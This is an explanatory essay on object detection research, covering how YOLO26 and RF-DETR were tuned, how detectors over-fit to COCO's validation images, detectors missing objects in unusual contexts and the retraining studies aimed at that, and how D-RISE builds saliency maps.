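An 8-by-8 box always contains a point of the finest grid, so a size of 8 is enough to correct the fault. Yet at that size, AP for small objects fell by 1.3 points. Jocher and colleagues suggest that 8 is too weak a correction, and that 32 is so strong that it disturbs the match between objects and grids of the right scale. But a weak correction should help a little or make no difference, and this one lowered AP. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since training the same detector twice rarely gives exactly the same AP, and the comparison has only one score for each size. The engineers knew what to repair because they understood the training signal,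 but they needed the score to find a repair that worked.

### Shifting the loss between the heads

The changing weights on the two heads' losses also began with an argument about training. The dense head trains more easily at first because it has more matches per object to learn from, but most users will run the one-to-one head. YOLOv10, an older detector, weighted both losses equally throughout training. Jocher and colleagues reasoned that training should favour the dense head early on and the one-to-one head later, and tried several schedules. The two weights always add up to 1, so the table gives only the dense head's.

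| Weight on dense head at start | At end | AP, one-to-one head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 46.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 46.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 46.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 46.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 46.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 46.3 |

Only the schedule that started at 0.8 beat equal weights. Starting at 0.9 follows the same reasoning, but it did slightly worse than equal weights. Jocher and colleagues conclude that the one-to-one head needs some weight from the beginning. That would explain why 0.8 did better than 1.0, which gives the head no weight at the start, but not why 0.9, which gives it a little, did no better than 1.0. They could use the 0.8 schedule without explaining this result.

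### Settings from an evolutionary search

The last change, to the hyperparameters, gave the dense head its largest gain, 0.6 points. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the step size, that training does not adjust. An evolutionary search changes some of them at random, trains a detector with the new values, keeps those that raise the score, and repeats. Jocher and colleagues published the COCO training settings that the search found for each size of YOLO26. The settings for the smallest version, "nano", differ a great deal from those for the next size up.

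| Setting | Nano | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Initial step size | 0.0054 | 0.00038 |
| Weight of the L1 loss | 9.04 | 0.96 |
| Chance of mirroring an image left to right | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Chance of pasting in extra objects | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Some of these values make sense, since a larger network can fit its training images too closely and pasting in extra objects makes the images more varied. Other values are harder to explain. A mirrored car is still a car, so mirroring half the images would be the natural choice, as Jocher and colleagues did in the earlier training on Objects365. They give no reason why the nano version should do better with more mirroring and the small one with less, or why the weight of the L1 loss should differ by a factor of nine.

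The engineers drew on their knowledge of the training signal for four of the nine changes: the L1 loss, STAL, the shifting loss and MuSGD. Together these added 1.0 point to the dense head's AP. They drew on their knowledge of hardware for the simpler box prediction and the one-to-one head, neither of which raised AP when introduced. They trained on Objects365 because more labelled images commonly help, and this added 0.4 points. The attention layer and the results of the search together added 0.8 points, and Jocher and colleagues give no reason for them beyond the higher score.

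These sums are rough, because the effect of a change depends on the rest of the detector. All the knowledge that went into the table would apply equally well if the 80 classes were types of cell under a microscope, because none of it concerns cars, vans or how they differ.

### RF-DETR tries thousands of layouts

In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) left more of the design to a program. RF-DETR is a transformer, a network built around attention, rather than a CNN. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. A 576 × 576 pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Layers of attention let the tokens exchange information. A decoder then turns each of up to 300 further tokens, called queries, into one candidate box. Training matches every labelled object with a single query, so RF-DETR does not need NMS.

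Five settings determine most of RF-DETR's speed and accuracy: the image resolution, the patch size, the number of decoder layers, the number of queries and the number of windows. Windows divide the image into regions, and in some layers each token exchanges information only with tokens in its own region, which saves time. Smaller patches generally raise accuracy but take longer to process.

Robinson and colleagues trained one network for all combinations of settings, instead of the usual separate network for each. At every step, the training program picked a resolution, a patch size and a number of windows at random, and updated the weights with them. The combinations share their weights, which the program resizes to fit the patches. The program kept the number of decoder layers and queries at its maximum, but engineers can drop some of either afterwards. They can drop layers because training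 applied the loss to every decoder layer's output, so each layer learned to produce usable boxes. Training took two to four times as long as usual.

Robinson and colleagues then searched all 6,468 combinations of 11 resolutions, 7 patch sizes, 7 numbers of decoder layers, 3 numbers of windows and 4 numbers of queries. Scoring them on COCO took about 10,000 hours of chip time, or two days on 200 chips. They selected a family of detectors from the combinations that no other beat on both speed and accuracy. The smallest has an AP of 48.0 and takes 2.3 milliseconds per image on a T4. The 2XL version has an AP of 60.1 and takes 17.2 milliseconds.

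The search itself improved accuracy less than one might expect. Robinson and colleagues built on LW-DETR, an earlier transformer detector whose medium version had an AP of 52.6.

| Change to LW-DETR, medium | AP | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 52.6 | 4.4 |
| Gentler training settings | 51.6 | 4.4 |
| DINOv2 backbone | 53.6 | 4.7 |
| More training on Objects365 | 54.3 | 4.7 |
| Training with random layouts | 54.6 | 4.7 |
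| Layout chosen by the search | 54.6 | 4.4 |

The largest gain came from DINOv2, a backbone that other researchers had trained on a vast number of unlabelled photographs. Robinson and colleagues tested the detector with four ready-made backbones, got scores between 50.4 and 54.3, and chose DINOv2. At this size, the layout found by the search made the detector faster but not more accurate.

Training with random layouts added 0.3 points before the search had chosen a layout. This surprised Robinson and colleagues, because the layout they tested used 14-pixel patches, a size that never occurred in the random training. They suspect that varying the layout, like varying the images, keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely.

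### How far the winning layouts can be explained

Robinson and colleagues also looked for reasons why certain settings worked best. They ran the search on RF100-VL, a set of 100 image collections from many fields, and compared the best settings for each collection with properties of its images. In a linear fit, how crowded the images were accounted for only 1.9 per cent of the variation in the best number of queries, even though each query can find at most one object. The number of classes accounted for only 2.6 per cent of the variation in the best number of decoder layers. Robinson and colleagues describe both correlations as strong, but by their own figures neither is statistically significant. Object size was a somewhat better guide to the number of tokens needed, accounting for 15 per cent of the variation. Collections with smaller objects tended to need more tokens.

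Accuracy in the winning layouts seemed to depend on how many patches, or tokens, the image was cut into, and much less on the resolution or the patch size separately. To test this, Robinson and colleagues fixed the resolution at 640 pixels and used patches of 27, 21 and 18 pixels, which gave about the same numbers of tokens as three of the winning layouts. The scores were nearly identical, although two of these patch sizes had never occurred in training. An engineer can use this result to predict how a new layout will score, but not to learn what the tokens represent or how the network uses them to identify a car.

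### Scores on COCO and on other images

RF-DETR's 2XL version was the first real-time detector to exceed 60 AP on COCO, though only narrowly. *RF-DETR vs YOLO26*, a page from RF-DETR's developer, Roboflow, lists it at 59.9, still the highest of the 60 detectors on the company's leaderboard. A larger version has an AP of 61.8 but takes 98 milliseconds per image, too slow for the 40-millisecond limit Robinson and colleagues set for real-time use. The largest YOLO26 reaches 57.5 AP with its dense head and 56.9 with its one-to-one head.

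A newer detector, GTR, comes close to 2XL's accuracy at a much higher speed. *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports an AP of 59.4 for the largest version. On an Nvidia RTX 4090, this version takes 2.1 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.2 for the extra-large RF-DETR, whose AP is 58.6, and 3.1 for the largest YOLO26. GTR replaces most of the computation-heavy attention with a running summary that each layer updates as it scans the patches in one direction.

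Feng and colleagues trained GTR's backbone to match the final output of a larger backbone, a version of DINOv3 adapted for detection, by penalising the squared difference between the two outputs for each patch. They point out that GTR can still compute the output in a different way. They could therefore pass on much of what made the larger network accurate without knowing how either network worked. Training on Objects365 before COCO then raised AP by about three points at every size.

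Scores from different sources are not strictly comparable. Ultralytics gives the medium version of YOLO11 an AP of 51.5, but Robinson and colleagues measured 49.7. The score fell to 48.3 when they stored the network's numbers in 16 bits, as engineers usually do for speed. The same conversion reduced another detector, D-FINE, from 55.1 to 0.5. They restored its score to 55.0 by changing how they exported the network, which again required knowledge of software but not of how the detector recognises objects.

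A more serious problem with tuning detectors for COCO is that engineers often choose settings by their scores on COCO's validation images and then report the score on those same images. If they try enough settings, some will score well partly because they happen to suit these photographs. Robinson and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the 100 collections in RF100-VL, and concluded from the results that several recent detectors had become over-fitted to COCO in this way.

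| Detector | AP on COCO | AP on RF100-VL |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11, nano | 37.1 | 55.5 |
| YOLO11, extra-large | 50.9 | 56.2 |
| RT-DETR, R18 | 49.0 | 59.6 |
| D-FINE, medium | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RF-DETR, nano | 48.0 | 57.8 |
| RF-DETR, 2XL | 60.1 | 63.3 |

The extra-large YOLO11 has about 22 times as many weights as the nano version. It scores 13.8 points higher on COCO but only 0.7 higher on RF100-VL. D-FINE's engineers developed it from RT-DETR and tuned it extensively on COCO's validation images. Its lead over RT-DETR shrinks from 6.0 points on COCO to 1.0 on RF100-VL. If a box needs an IoU of only 0.5 to count as correct, D-FINE scores slightly lower than RT-DETR on RF100-VL, with 85.5 against 85.7.

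Comparing D-FINE with RT-DETR gives good evidence of over-fitting, because the two detectors have so much in common. But the effect is milder than Robinson and colleagues suggest when they write that D-FINE underperforms RT-DETR, since D-FINE is still ahead at this size by the usual AP. The figures for YOLO11 have other possible explanations. One is that many of the 100 collections are small, which favours detectors like RF-DETR whose backbones were already trained on a vast number of photographs.

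RF-DETR's score on COCO carries the same risk, because its layout was chosen as one of the best of 6,468 on the validation images. Robinson and colleagues therefore took the layouts chosen on COCO and trained them on RF100-VL without a new search. The medium version kept most of its advantage over LW-DETR, with an AP of 61.2 compared with 59.8 for LW-DETR and 61.7 for layouts chosen separately for each collection.

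Robinson and colleagues did not test YOLO26. Jocher and colleagues used COCO scores to choose its enlarged size of 16 pixels and its loss schedule, and they list wider testing as future work. Even RF100-VL can't replace a test of how well either detector detects a familiar object against an unusual background.

Engineers can sometimes use their knowledge of the world to spot a problem with a setting before they see any scores. They train some detectors on images turned upside down, which makes the training set more varied. Robinson and colleagues advise against this for a self-driving car, because the detector might mistake reflections in puddles for people.

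### Rahimi, LeCun and progress without theory

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht received an award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Rahimi caused a quarrel by saying in his speech that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018), he was complaining about a growing number of tricks that work in practice but that researchers understand very poorly. The post's author, who teaches cryptography, says that cryptography was also like alchemy before it had a modern theory, and adds that alchemists made useful discoveries too.

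In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Facebook's Yann LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought that Rahimi's attitude could do damage. Researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed. LeCun compared using only methods with a good theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

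Rahimi and LeCun both wanted more theory and accepted that practice was ahead of it, but they disagreed about whether the field was at fault. LeCun's examples show that a useful invention can come before its theory, but in all of them the theory was eventually found. Alchemists also had working recipes, and their theory turned out to be wrong. So a method's success doesn't show whether it is more like LeCun's examples or like alchemy.

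YOLO26 and RF-DETR support LeCun's view that it is worth going ahead without a theory. Jocher and colleagues had no theory predicting that 16 pixels would work better than 8, and if they had waited for one they would still be using the old rule. MuSGD and DINOv2 raised accuracy although nobody fully understands why they work so well. In RF-DETR, an explanation came after the invention. Robinson and colleagues found that the number of tokens mattered more than resolution or patch size, and then tested the idea.

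Rahimi's complaint applies to both detectors. Their engineers often explained a result after seeing it, and some of their explanations do not fit their own tables, as with the 8-pixel size in STAL and the supposedly strong correlations in RF-DETR. Without a theory of why a setting works, D-FINE's engineers could not tell from the COCO score how much of their gain would carry over to other images.

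In 2018, Rahimi and several colleagues recommended removing the parts of a new method one at a time to see whether it still worked, according to *Google AI Expert*, an article from Live Science. Jocher and colleagues did something similar for YOLO26 by adding parts one at a time. Their table shows that the largest gain came from a search, not a new idea.

The theory is still largely missing. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that engineers still train networks with methods found mostly by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. They are nevertheless optimistic, and like LeCun they cite steam engines and aeroplanes. They think the obstacle is complexity, since every weight and slope can be measured. They point to simple laws that already predict how a network's performance improves with its size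 and training data, and to methods for carrying settings over from small networks to large ones. One of their aims is to greatly reduce the need for hyperparameter searches.

Such a theory would describe training mainly through averages over the whole network. It might predict the best loss schedule for YOLO26, but it would not identify the channels that a particular trained detector uses to tell a car from a van. Simon and colleagues leave that work to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. They compare the theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

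## Detectors miss objects in unusual surroundings

COCO's photographs mostly show objects in their usual places, so a detector can learn from an object's context, meaning everything else in the image, as well as from the object itself. The detector's score on COCO does little to reveal this, because the test photographs contain the same combinations of objects and surroundings. Researchers measure how much detectors rely on context by placing familiar objects in unfamiliar scenes and counting how many the detectors miss.

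### An elephant in a living room

In an early demonstration, *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at various places in a photograph of a living room. They then ran a version of Faster R-CNN that was among the most accurate detectors of the time. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and some books, and label a chair as a couch.

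They then slid pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. In 4.5 per cent of the positions where the pasted object overlapped none of the original detections, those detections still changed substantially. Copying an object to another place in its own photograph caused similar mistakes, so rare combinations of classes were not the only cause.

In another test, the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the bounding box did not change the label. When the researchers also blacked out everything inside the box except the cat, the label changed to "cat". When they filled the area outside the box with random noise, it changed to "dog". So pixels that did not belong to the cat, both inside and outside the box, could change the label.

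An object's surroundings can affect whether it is detected because an activation in a late layer depends, through the layers below, on a large part of the image. As Tsotsos told Quanta Magazine in *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, "By the top of the neural network you have everything connected to everything". This doesn't explain which surroundings will affect a detection, or by what steps.

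### Familiar objects on new backgrounds

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors: Faster R-CNN, the medium-sized YOLO26, and the transformers RF-DETR, D-FINE and Deformable DETR. For their main experiment, they took 1,079 COCO photographs that each had one labelled object, cut out the object and pasted it onto 30 new backgrounds. The backgrounds came from Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and contained no detectable objects.

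The study used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) to measure how well an object fits a scene. NPMI compares how often the object and the scene occur together with how often they would by chance.

NPMI = log(P(both) / (P(object) × P(scene))) / −log P(both)

If an object and a kind of scene each occur in 10 per cent of images and occur together in 5 per cent, they coincide five times as often as the 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent expected by chance. With logarithms to base 2, the numerator is log 5 = 2.32, the denominator is −log 0.05 = 4.32, and NPMI is about 0.54. NPMI is 1 for two things that always occur together, 0 for two that occur together as often as chance predicts, and −1 for two that never occur together. A pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with the inside of a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

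Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated these frequencies by running another detector, YOLO-World, on about 1.8 million photographs. If YOLO-World also misses objects in unlikely scenes, the estimates for those combinations will be too low.

The table compares results on the new backgrounds with those on the original photographs. A miss is a labelled object that the detector did not find with a confidence of at least 0.25. The last column gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, as a share of its value on the original photographs.

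| Detector | Misses | False alarms | Share of AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | 0.89 |
| RF-DETR, large | +184% | −53% | 0.78 |
| YOLO26, medium | +159% | −48% | 0.93 |
| D-FINE, large | +152% | −33% | 0.87 |
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | 0.81 |

Faster R-CNN missed more than three times as many objects as before. But these figures are averages over the whole NPMI scale, so extreme combinations count for much more than they would in ordinary photographs.

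The size of the effect depends heavily on how the backgrounds are chosen. As a control, Zlotnikov and colleagues also ranked backgrounds by a measure based only on spelling, which in effect chose them at random. Misses rose by 126 per cent for Faster R-CNN and 71 per cent for YOLO26. With a third measure, based on how often objects and settings occur together in COCO's captions, YOLO26 missed 15 per cent fewer objects than in the original photographs, and D-FINE and Deformable DETR also missed fewer. The total number of predictions fell with every measure, but misses did not always rise, so Zlotnikov and colleagues' claim that the effect is robust to the choice of measure holds for predictions but not for misses.

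They also altered objects within their original scenes. Rotating an object raised misses by 94 per cent on average, and shrinking it raised them by 106 per cent, but both change the object's own pixels as well as its relation to the scene. Moving an object elsewhere in the photograph, which keeps its appearance the same, raised misses by only 16 per cent on average and hardly affected YOLO26.

An object's position may matter more in some scenes. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), researchers used an image generator to add a robot at random places on a road. Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects described in text, consistently missed the robot in certain parts of the image. The researchers concluded that misses depended more on where an object was than on what it was.

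Replacing the whole background with a single colour removes all context, yet it raised misses by only 13 per cent on average. In the closest comparison, which also used nearly all the COCO photographs, replacing the background with natural scenes raised misses by 24 to 72 per cent. The wrong scene seems to interfere with detection as well as removing useful clues. But some of the difference may arise because objects are easier to pick out against a plain colour.

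### Why AP fell so little

YOLO26's misses rose by 159 per cent, but it kept 93 per cent of its AP. Both can be true if it missed few objects to begin with. Suppose a detector makes no false alarms and misses 42 of 1,000 objects. If its misses rise by 159 per cent, to 109, it finds 891 objects instead of 958, or 93 per cent as many. Without false alarms, AP equals the share of objects found, so AP also falls to 93 per cent of its original value.

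Removing false alarms also raises AP, because each one that ranks above a correct detection lowers it. YOLO26 produced 48 per cent fewer false alarms on the new backgrounds.

A fixed confidence threshold can widen the disagreement further. Halving all of a detector's confidences would not change their order, so an AP computed from the full list would stay the same. But a detection with a confidence of 0.4 would fall to 0.2, and the object would count as a miss at a threshold of 0.25. This probably matters less here, because Zlotnikov and colleagues applied the 0.25 threshold throughout their main tests.

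AP can also fail to show differences between detectors. All five detectors lost about half their AP on COCO-O, a collection that includes paintings, cartoons and sketches of objects in COCO's classes. But in the natural-background test that used nearly all the COCO photographs, YOLO26's misses rose by 24 per cent and Faster R-CNN's by 72 per cent.

### Scenes that fit too well

The detectors did best on backgrounds that were neither very unlikely nor very typical for the object. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the combinations of object and background into five equal groups by NPMI and compared each group with the original photographs. They looked for "candidates", predicted boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object and a confidence of at least 0.01.

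| NPMI of object and background | Objects with a candidate | Confidence of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Reliance on context would explain the losses at the top of the table. For the losses at the bottom, Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns from familiar scenes, such as the usual size, lighting and position of a car in a street. A pasted car may not fit these patterns even though cars belong in streets. They did not test this explanation. One test would be to correct the car's size and lighting and see whether the detections return.

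A similar pattern appeared in unedited photographs. A classifier labelled the scene in each of 4,952 COCO images, which gave 36,335 object-scene pairs. When these pairs were ranked by compatibility, all five detectors did best on the middle fifth. Compared with that fifth, AP was 23 to 35 per cent lower and misses were 29 to 66 per cent higher for the least compatible fifth. For the most compatible fifth, AP was 6 to 14 per cent lower and misses were 8 to 23 per cent higher.

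Pasting cannot explain this result because the photographs were unedited, but they differ in many ways other than context. For example, a street full of cars is a highly compatible scene for a car, but many of the cars in it are small or partly hidden. Objects in unlikely scenes may also be harder to see for reasons unrelated to context.

### Objects in unusual company

In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the other objects in an image instead of the scene. For pairs of COCO classes, they computed NPMI, which measures how often two classes appear together compared with chance. Toasters and microwaves often appear together, toasters and cars rarely do, and toasters and giraffes never do in COCO's training photographs. For each class, they compared photographs that show it among typical companions to photographs that show it among atypical ones.

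| Model | Kind | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, Swin-L backbone | detector | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | detector | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 | classifier | 8.6 |
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 backbone | detector | 9.5 |
| CLIP | classifier | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | classifier | 11.0 |

All of these models scored higher when objects appeared alongside the things that usually accompany them, and so did a fifth family, language models that accept images. The detectors are transformers, though one has a CNN backbone. The score gaps for detectors and classifiers are not directly comparable, because the two are scored with different kinds of measure.

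Only 389 COCO photographs passed the test for unusual combinations of objects, so Gairola and colleagues built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 artificial scenes. A program chooses a main object and up to five others, and a language model usually plans where to put them. The language model then writes a caption, and an image generator produces the scene from it. Another program finds and outlines the requested objects, and further checks remove scenes with missing or unwanted objects. Fewer than half the generated scenes were kept.

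When an object appeared with four others, Co-DINO with the ResNet-50 backbone had an AP of 85.5 if the objects typically appear together and 77.3 if they don't. A DINOv3 classifier trained on COCO dropped much further, from 88.6 to 48.0 on a different 100-point scale. The test excluded scenes whose objects a program could not find, which may have made it easier for detectors, so their true gap could be larger.

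Making the models larger reduced the gap but did not close it. OpenCLIP's gap on the artificial scenes fell from 16.5 to 11.0 points between its smallest and largest versions, and DINOv3's fell from 28.1 to 19.8. More training data did not help. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, had a gap of 10.8 points, while an OpenCLIP model of the same size, trained on two billion, had a gap of 14.7. Both comparisons used classifiers, so they are weaker evidence about detectors.

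### Pasted images and useful context

Images with pasted objects look artificial, so a detector might miss an object because of its cut edges rather than its surroundings. Rosenfeld and colleagues named this as a possible cause of their results. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried five ways of blending objects into backgrounds, from plain pasting to heavy smoothing with adjusted brightness. The size of the effect varied, but all five gave the same general pattern.

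The middle row of the table of candidates is stronger evidence. The objects in that row were cut and pasted in the same way, but only 3.6 per cent fewer had a candidate, compared with 22.5 per cent fewer on the least compatible backgrounds. Pasting alone therefore explains little of the 22.5 per cent drop, unless cut edges stand out more on unlikely backgrounds.

STRANGE-Bench avoids cut edges by generating each scene as a whole. To check that the objects were recognisable, Gairola and colleagues asked people to list everything they could identify in 200 scenes from an early version. People named the main object in 98.3 per cent of scenes where it appeared alone on a natural background, and in 97.3 per cent of scenes where it appeared with objects it never appears with in COCO. The DINOv3 classifier's score fell from 98.0 to 67.0 per cent on the same scenes. This rules out defects that people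 would notice as the cause of the drop, but a network may react to traces of image generation that people can't see.

The gap might also reflect the statistics that Gairola and colleagues used to define it. When they used Objects365 to redefine which objects typically appear together and re-sorted the COCO images, the gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, but none disappeared. On Objects365's own photographs, Co-DINO's gap was 4.6 points, about half its gap on COCO.

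A different objection is that using context often makes detectors more accurate. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a blurred object that is hard to recognise alone but is probably a keyboard if it is in front of a monitor. Suppose the blur looks equally like a keyboard and a baking tray, and keyboards are 50 times as common as trays in front of monitors. A detector that labels the blur "keyboard" there will be right 50 times out of 51. It will miss the occasional tray, but a detector that ignored the monitor would make far more mistakes.

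Any system that makes good use of uncertain evidence will therefore miss more hard-to-see objects in atypical scenes than in typical ones. This gap becomes a fault when the objects are easy to see, and the comparison with people suggests that they often are in STRANGE-Bench. Zlotnikov and colleagues did not compare detectors with people, so people may also have missed some of the objects that detectors missed in their study.

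### Whether candidates fail to form

Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that unusual surroundings mainly stop detectors from forming candidates, rather than lowering the confidence of candidates that form. Many more objects lost their candidate than one would expect from the small changes in confidence, and lowering the threshold to 0.01 recovered only some of the missed objects.

But they inferred this from the detectors' outputs. YOLO26 and RF-DETR compute a fixed number of boxes whatever the image shows, so "no candidate" can only mean that every box near the object had a confidence below 0.01 or was badly placed. The confidence column also leaves out objects that had a candidate in only one of the two images. If an object's confidence fell from 0.3 to 0.005, the drop would count as a lost candidate and would not lower the average confidence.

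Evidence from inside the networks could show whether a detector never proposed the missed object or proposed it and then rejected it. Faster R-CNN proposes boxes in one stage and classifies them in the next, so researchers could check whether it still proposes a box around the missed object. If it does, the classifier rejected that box.

With any of the detectors, researchers could also store the activations at the object's position in the original photograph and insert them in the same layer while the detector processes the image with the new background. If the detector then found the object, the new surroundings had probably already altered the object's features by that layer. If it still missed the object, the surroundings were probably interfering in later layers. The test would be imperfect because the stored activations also carry information about the old background. Heat maps and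 scores for individual channels could help researchers decide where to look.

### Retraining on unusual combinations

Both teams reduced the problem by changing the training images, without finding out which channels caused it. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26 on COCO plus about 11,000 altered images, using a different alteration for each version. The retrained versions missed 9 to 22 per cent fewer objects on ordinary photographs than a version trained on COCO alone.

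They also report a rise in AP from 0.877 to as much as 0.904. But in every row of their results, AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1, so the "AP" behaves like the share of objects found, which false alarms don't reduce. The retrained versions also made 22 to 36 per cent more predictions, so some of the improvement may come simply from predicting more boxes.

Training with replaced backgrounds helped only slightly on new backgrounds, raising the share of AP kept from 0.346 to 0.385. Zlotnikov and colleagues do not explain why 0.346 is so far below the 0.93 in the main experiment. Training on rotated objects helped much more against rotation, raising the share from 0.594 to 0.823.

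They also write that training with replaced backgrounds improved results on the other alterations by 11.3 points. But the original detector's average includes its results on new backgrounds, where it did worst, while the retrained detector's average excludes them. When both averages cover the same four alterations, the improvement is less than one point.

Earlier methods pasted extra objects into training images at random. Gairola and colleagues changed how often objects appear together in training. Their method, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, favours pasting objects from classes that rarely appear with the class of the largest object in the image.

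weight of a class = e^(3.5 × (1 − NPMI) / 2)

A class that never appears with the largest object has an NPMI of −1 and a weight of e^3.5, or about 33. A class that appears with it as often as chance predicts has a weight of 5.8, and one with an NPMI of 0.54 has a weight of 2.2. The program is therefore about 15 times as likely to paste in a class that never appears with the largest object as one with an NPMI of 0.54. It uses this rule late in training, along with 7,805 generated scenes of unusual combinations. It then averages the resulting network's parameters with those of a network trained without this late stage.

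| Training of Co-DINO, ResNet-50 backbone | AP on COCO | Gap on COCO | Gap on STRANGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Pasting real objects | 52.1 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Same, with the new sampling | 52.9 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Pasting real and generated objects | 50.9 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Same, with the new sampling | 51.4 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

The gap almost disappeared on the artificial scenes, though ordinary pasting had already removed most of it. On real photographs it fell only from 9.2 to 8.5 at best. One possible reason is that the extra training scenes came from the same generator as the artificial test scenes. Gairola and colleagues checked this with classes absent from the extra scenes and with a smaller version of the generator, and the new sampling still helped both times. But neither check explains why so much of the gap remained on real photographs.

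Gairola and colleagues also tried removing an object's companions from training images, so that a DINOv3 classifier would have to learn from the object alone. This reduced the gap on artificial scenes only from 20.0 to 18.2 and widened it on COCO from 4.8 to 5.2. They suggest that a network needs to see varied companions, and that removing them reduces that variety. Removing companions sounds at least as sensible as adding unusual ones, so they had to run the experiment to find out how it would perform.

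### Whether testing can replace understanding

These results support the view that engineers don't need to understand the mechanism if they test thoroughly. Both teams found a weakness that COCO's usual score doesn't reveal, measured it and reduced it without tracing any channels. Even if they had been able to explain the mechanism, they would have needed the same tests to show that a repair worked. A correct explanation might still have led someone to try removing companion objects from the training images.

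There is better evidence that testing finds the weakness than that it helps repair it. Most of the gap on real photographs remained after retraining, and neither team could say why. A list of the channels that carry information about companion objects might have shown whether the retrained detector still used those channels, but nobody has yet compared this approach with testing on this problem.

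Testing also depends on someone choosing what to vary. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* points out that any collection of images shows each object in only a limited number of contexts. In COCO's validation photographs, 49 per cent of the possible pairs of classes never appear together. Generated images can supply the missing pairs, but COCO's 80 classes also form 82,160 groups of three and about 1.6 million groups of four, and each group can vary in lighting, viewpoint and the objects' positions.

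The list of classes also limits what researchers can test. They can combine all 80 of COCO's classes and never test a detector on a crisp packet, which isn't one of them. If the Baltimore County students' account is correct, Omnilert's software mistook a crisp packet for a gun. The company could now photograph hundreds of crisp packets in students' hands and retrain its detector on them. A test on new photographs would show whether the detector still made this mistake, but not which other objects it would mistake for guns.

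## D-RISE shows which image regions a detection depends on

A heat map, or saliency map, shows how strongly each region of an image affected one output of a network. Changing the backgrounds of many photographs shows that surroundings affect detectors in general, but a heat map can show which part of one photograph mattered for one detection. D-RISE makes heat maps for almost any object detector by hiding random parts of the image and running the detector again. It uses only the detector's outputs, not its weights or activations.

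### Why detectors need their own heat maps

Most heat-map methods were designed for image classifiers, where they explain a single number, such as the score for "person". A detector computes thousands of candidate boxes, each with a position and a score for every class. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, point out that heat maps for a detector must account for both what an object is and where it is, and must distinguish neighbouring or overlapping objects.

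Grad-CAM, a common method for explaining classifiers, calculates how fast the class score would rise if the activations in each channel of a late layer grew, averaged over all positions. It multiplies each channel's feature map by this average and adds up the results. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020), which introduced D-RISE, showed why this fails on the detector YOLOv3. One feature map in YOLOv3's last layer contains the "person" scores of many boxes, so when Grad-CAM is used to explain the detection of one person, it returns that whole map, which highlights the other people too.

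In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), researchers tracked volunteers' eyes as they searched driving photographs for vehicles. For two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, the areas where people looked were generally a better guide to which parts of an image affected detection than heat maps made from the detectors' gradients. The same kinds of heat map had worked well on classifiers.

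### How D-RISE works

Suppose a detector has found a pair of skis, and an engineer wants to know which parts of the image led to that detection. D-RISE divides the image into a coarse grid, often 16 by 16 cells, and hides each cell with a probability of one half. It softens the borders between hidden and visible cells and shifts the grid by a random amount. Then it runs the detector on the masked image.

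The new boxes usually differ a little from the original one, so D-RISE compares each of them with the original detection to find which, if any, still represents the skis.

similarity = IoU × class similarity × objectness

Objectness is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object of any class. YOLOv3 outputs this number, but Faster R-CNN doesn't, so D-RISE leaves it out for that detector. Class similarity measures how closely the proportions of two lists of class scores match. The original detection's list has a 1 for skis and a 0 for everything else. If the new box has 0.6 for skis, 0.3 for snowboard and 0 for the rest, the class similarity is 0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.89.

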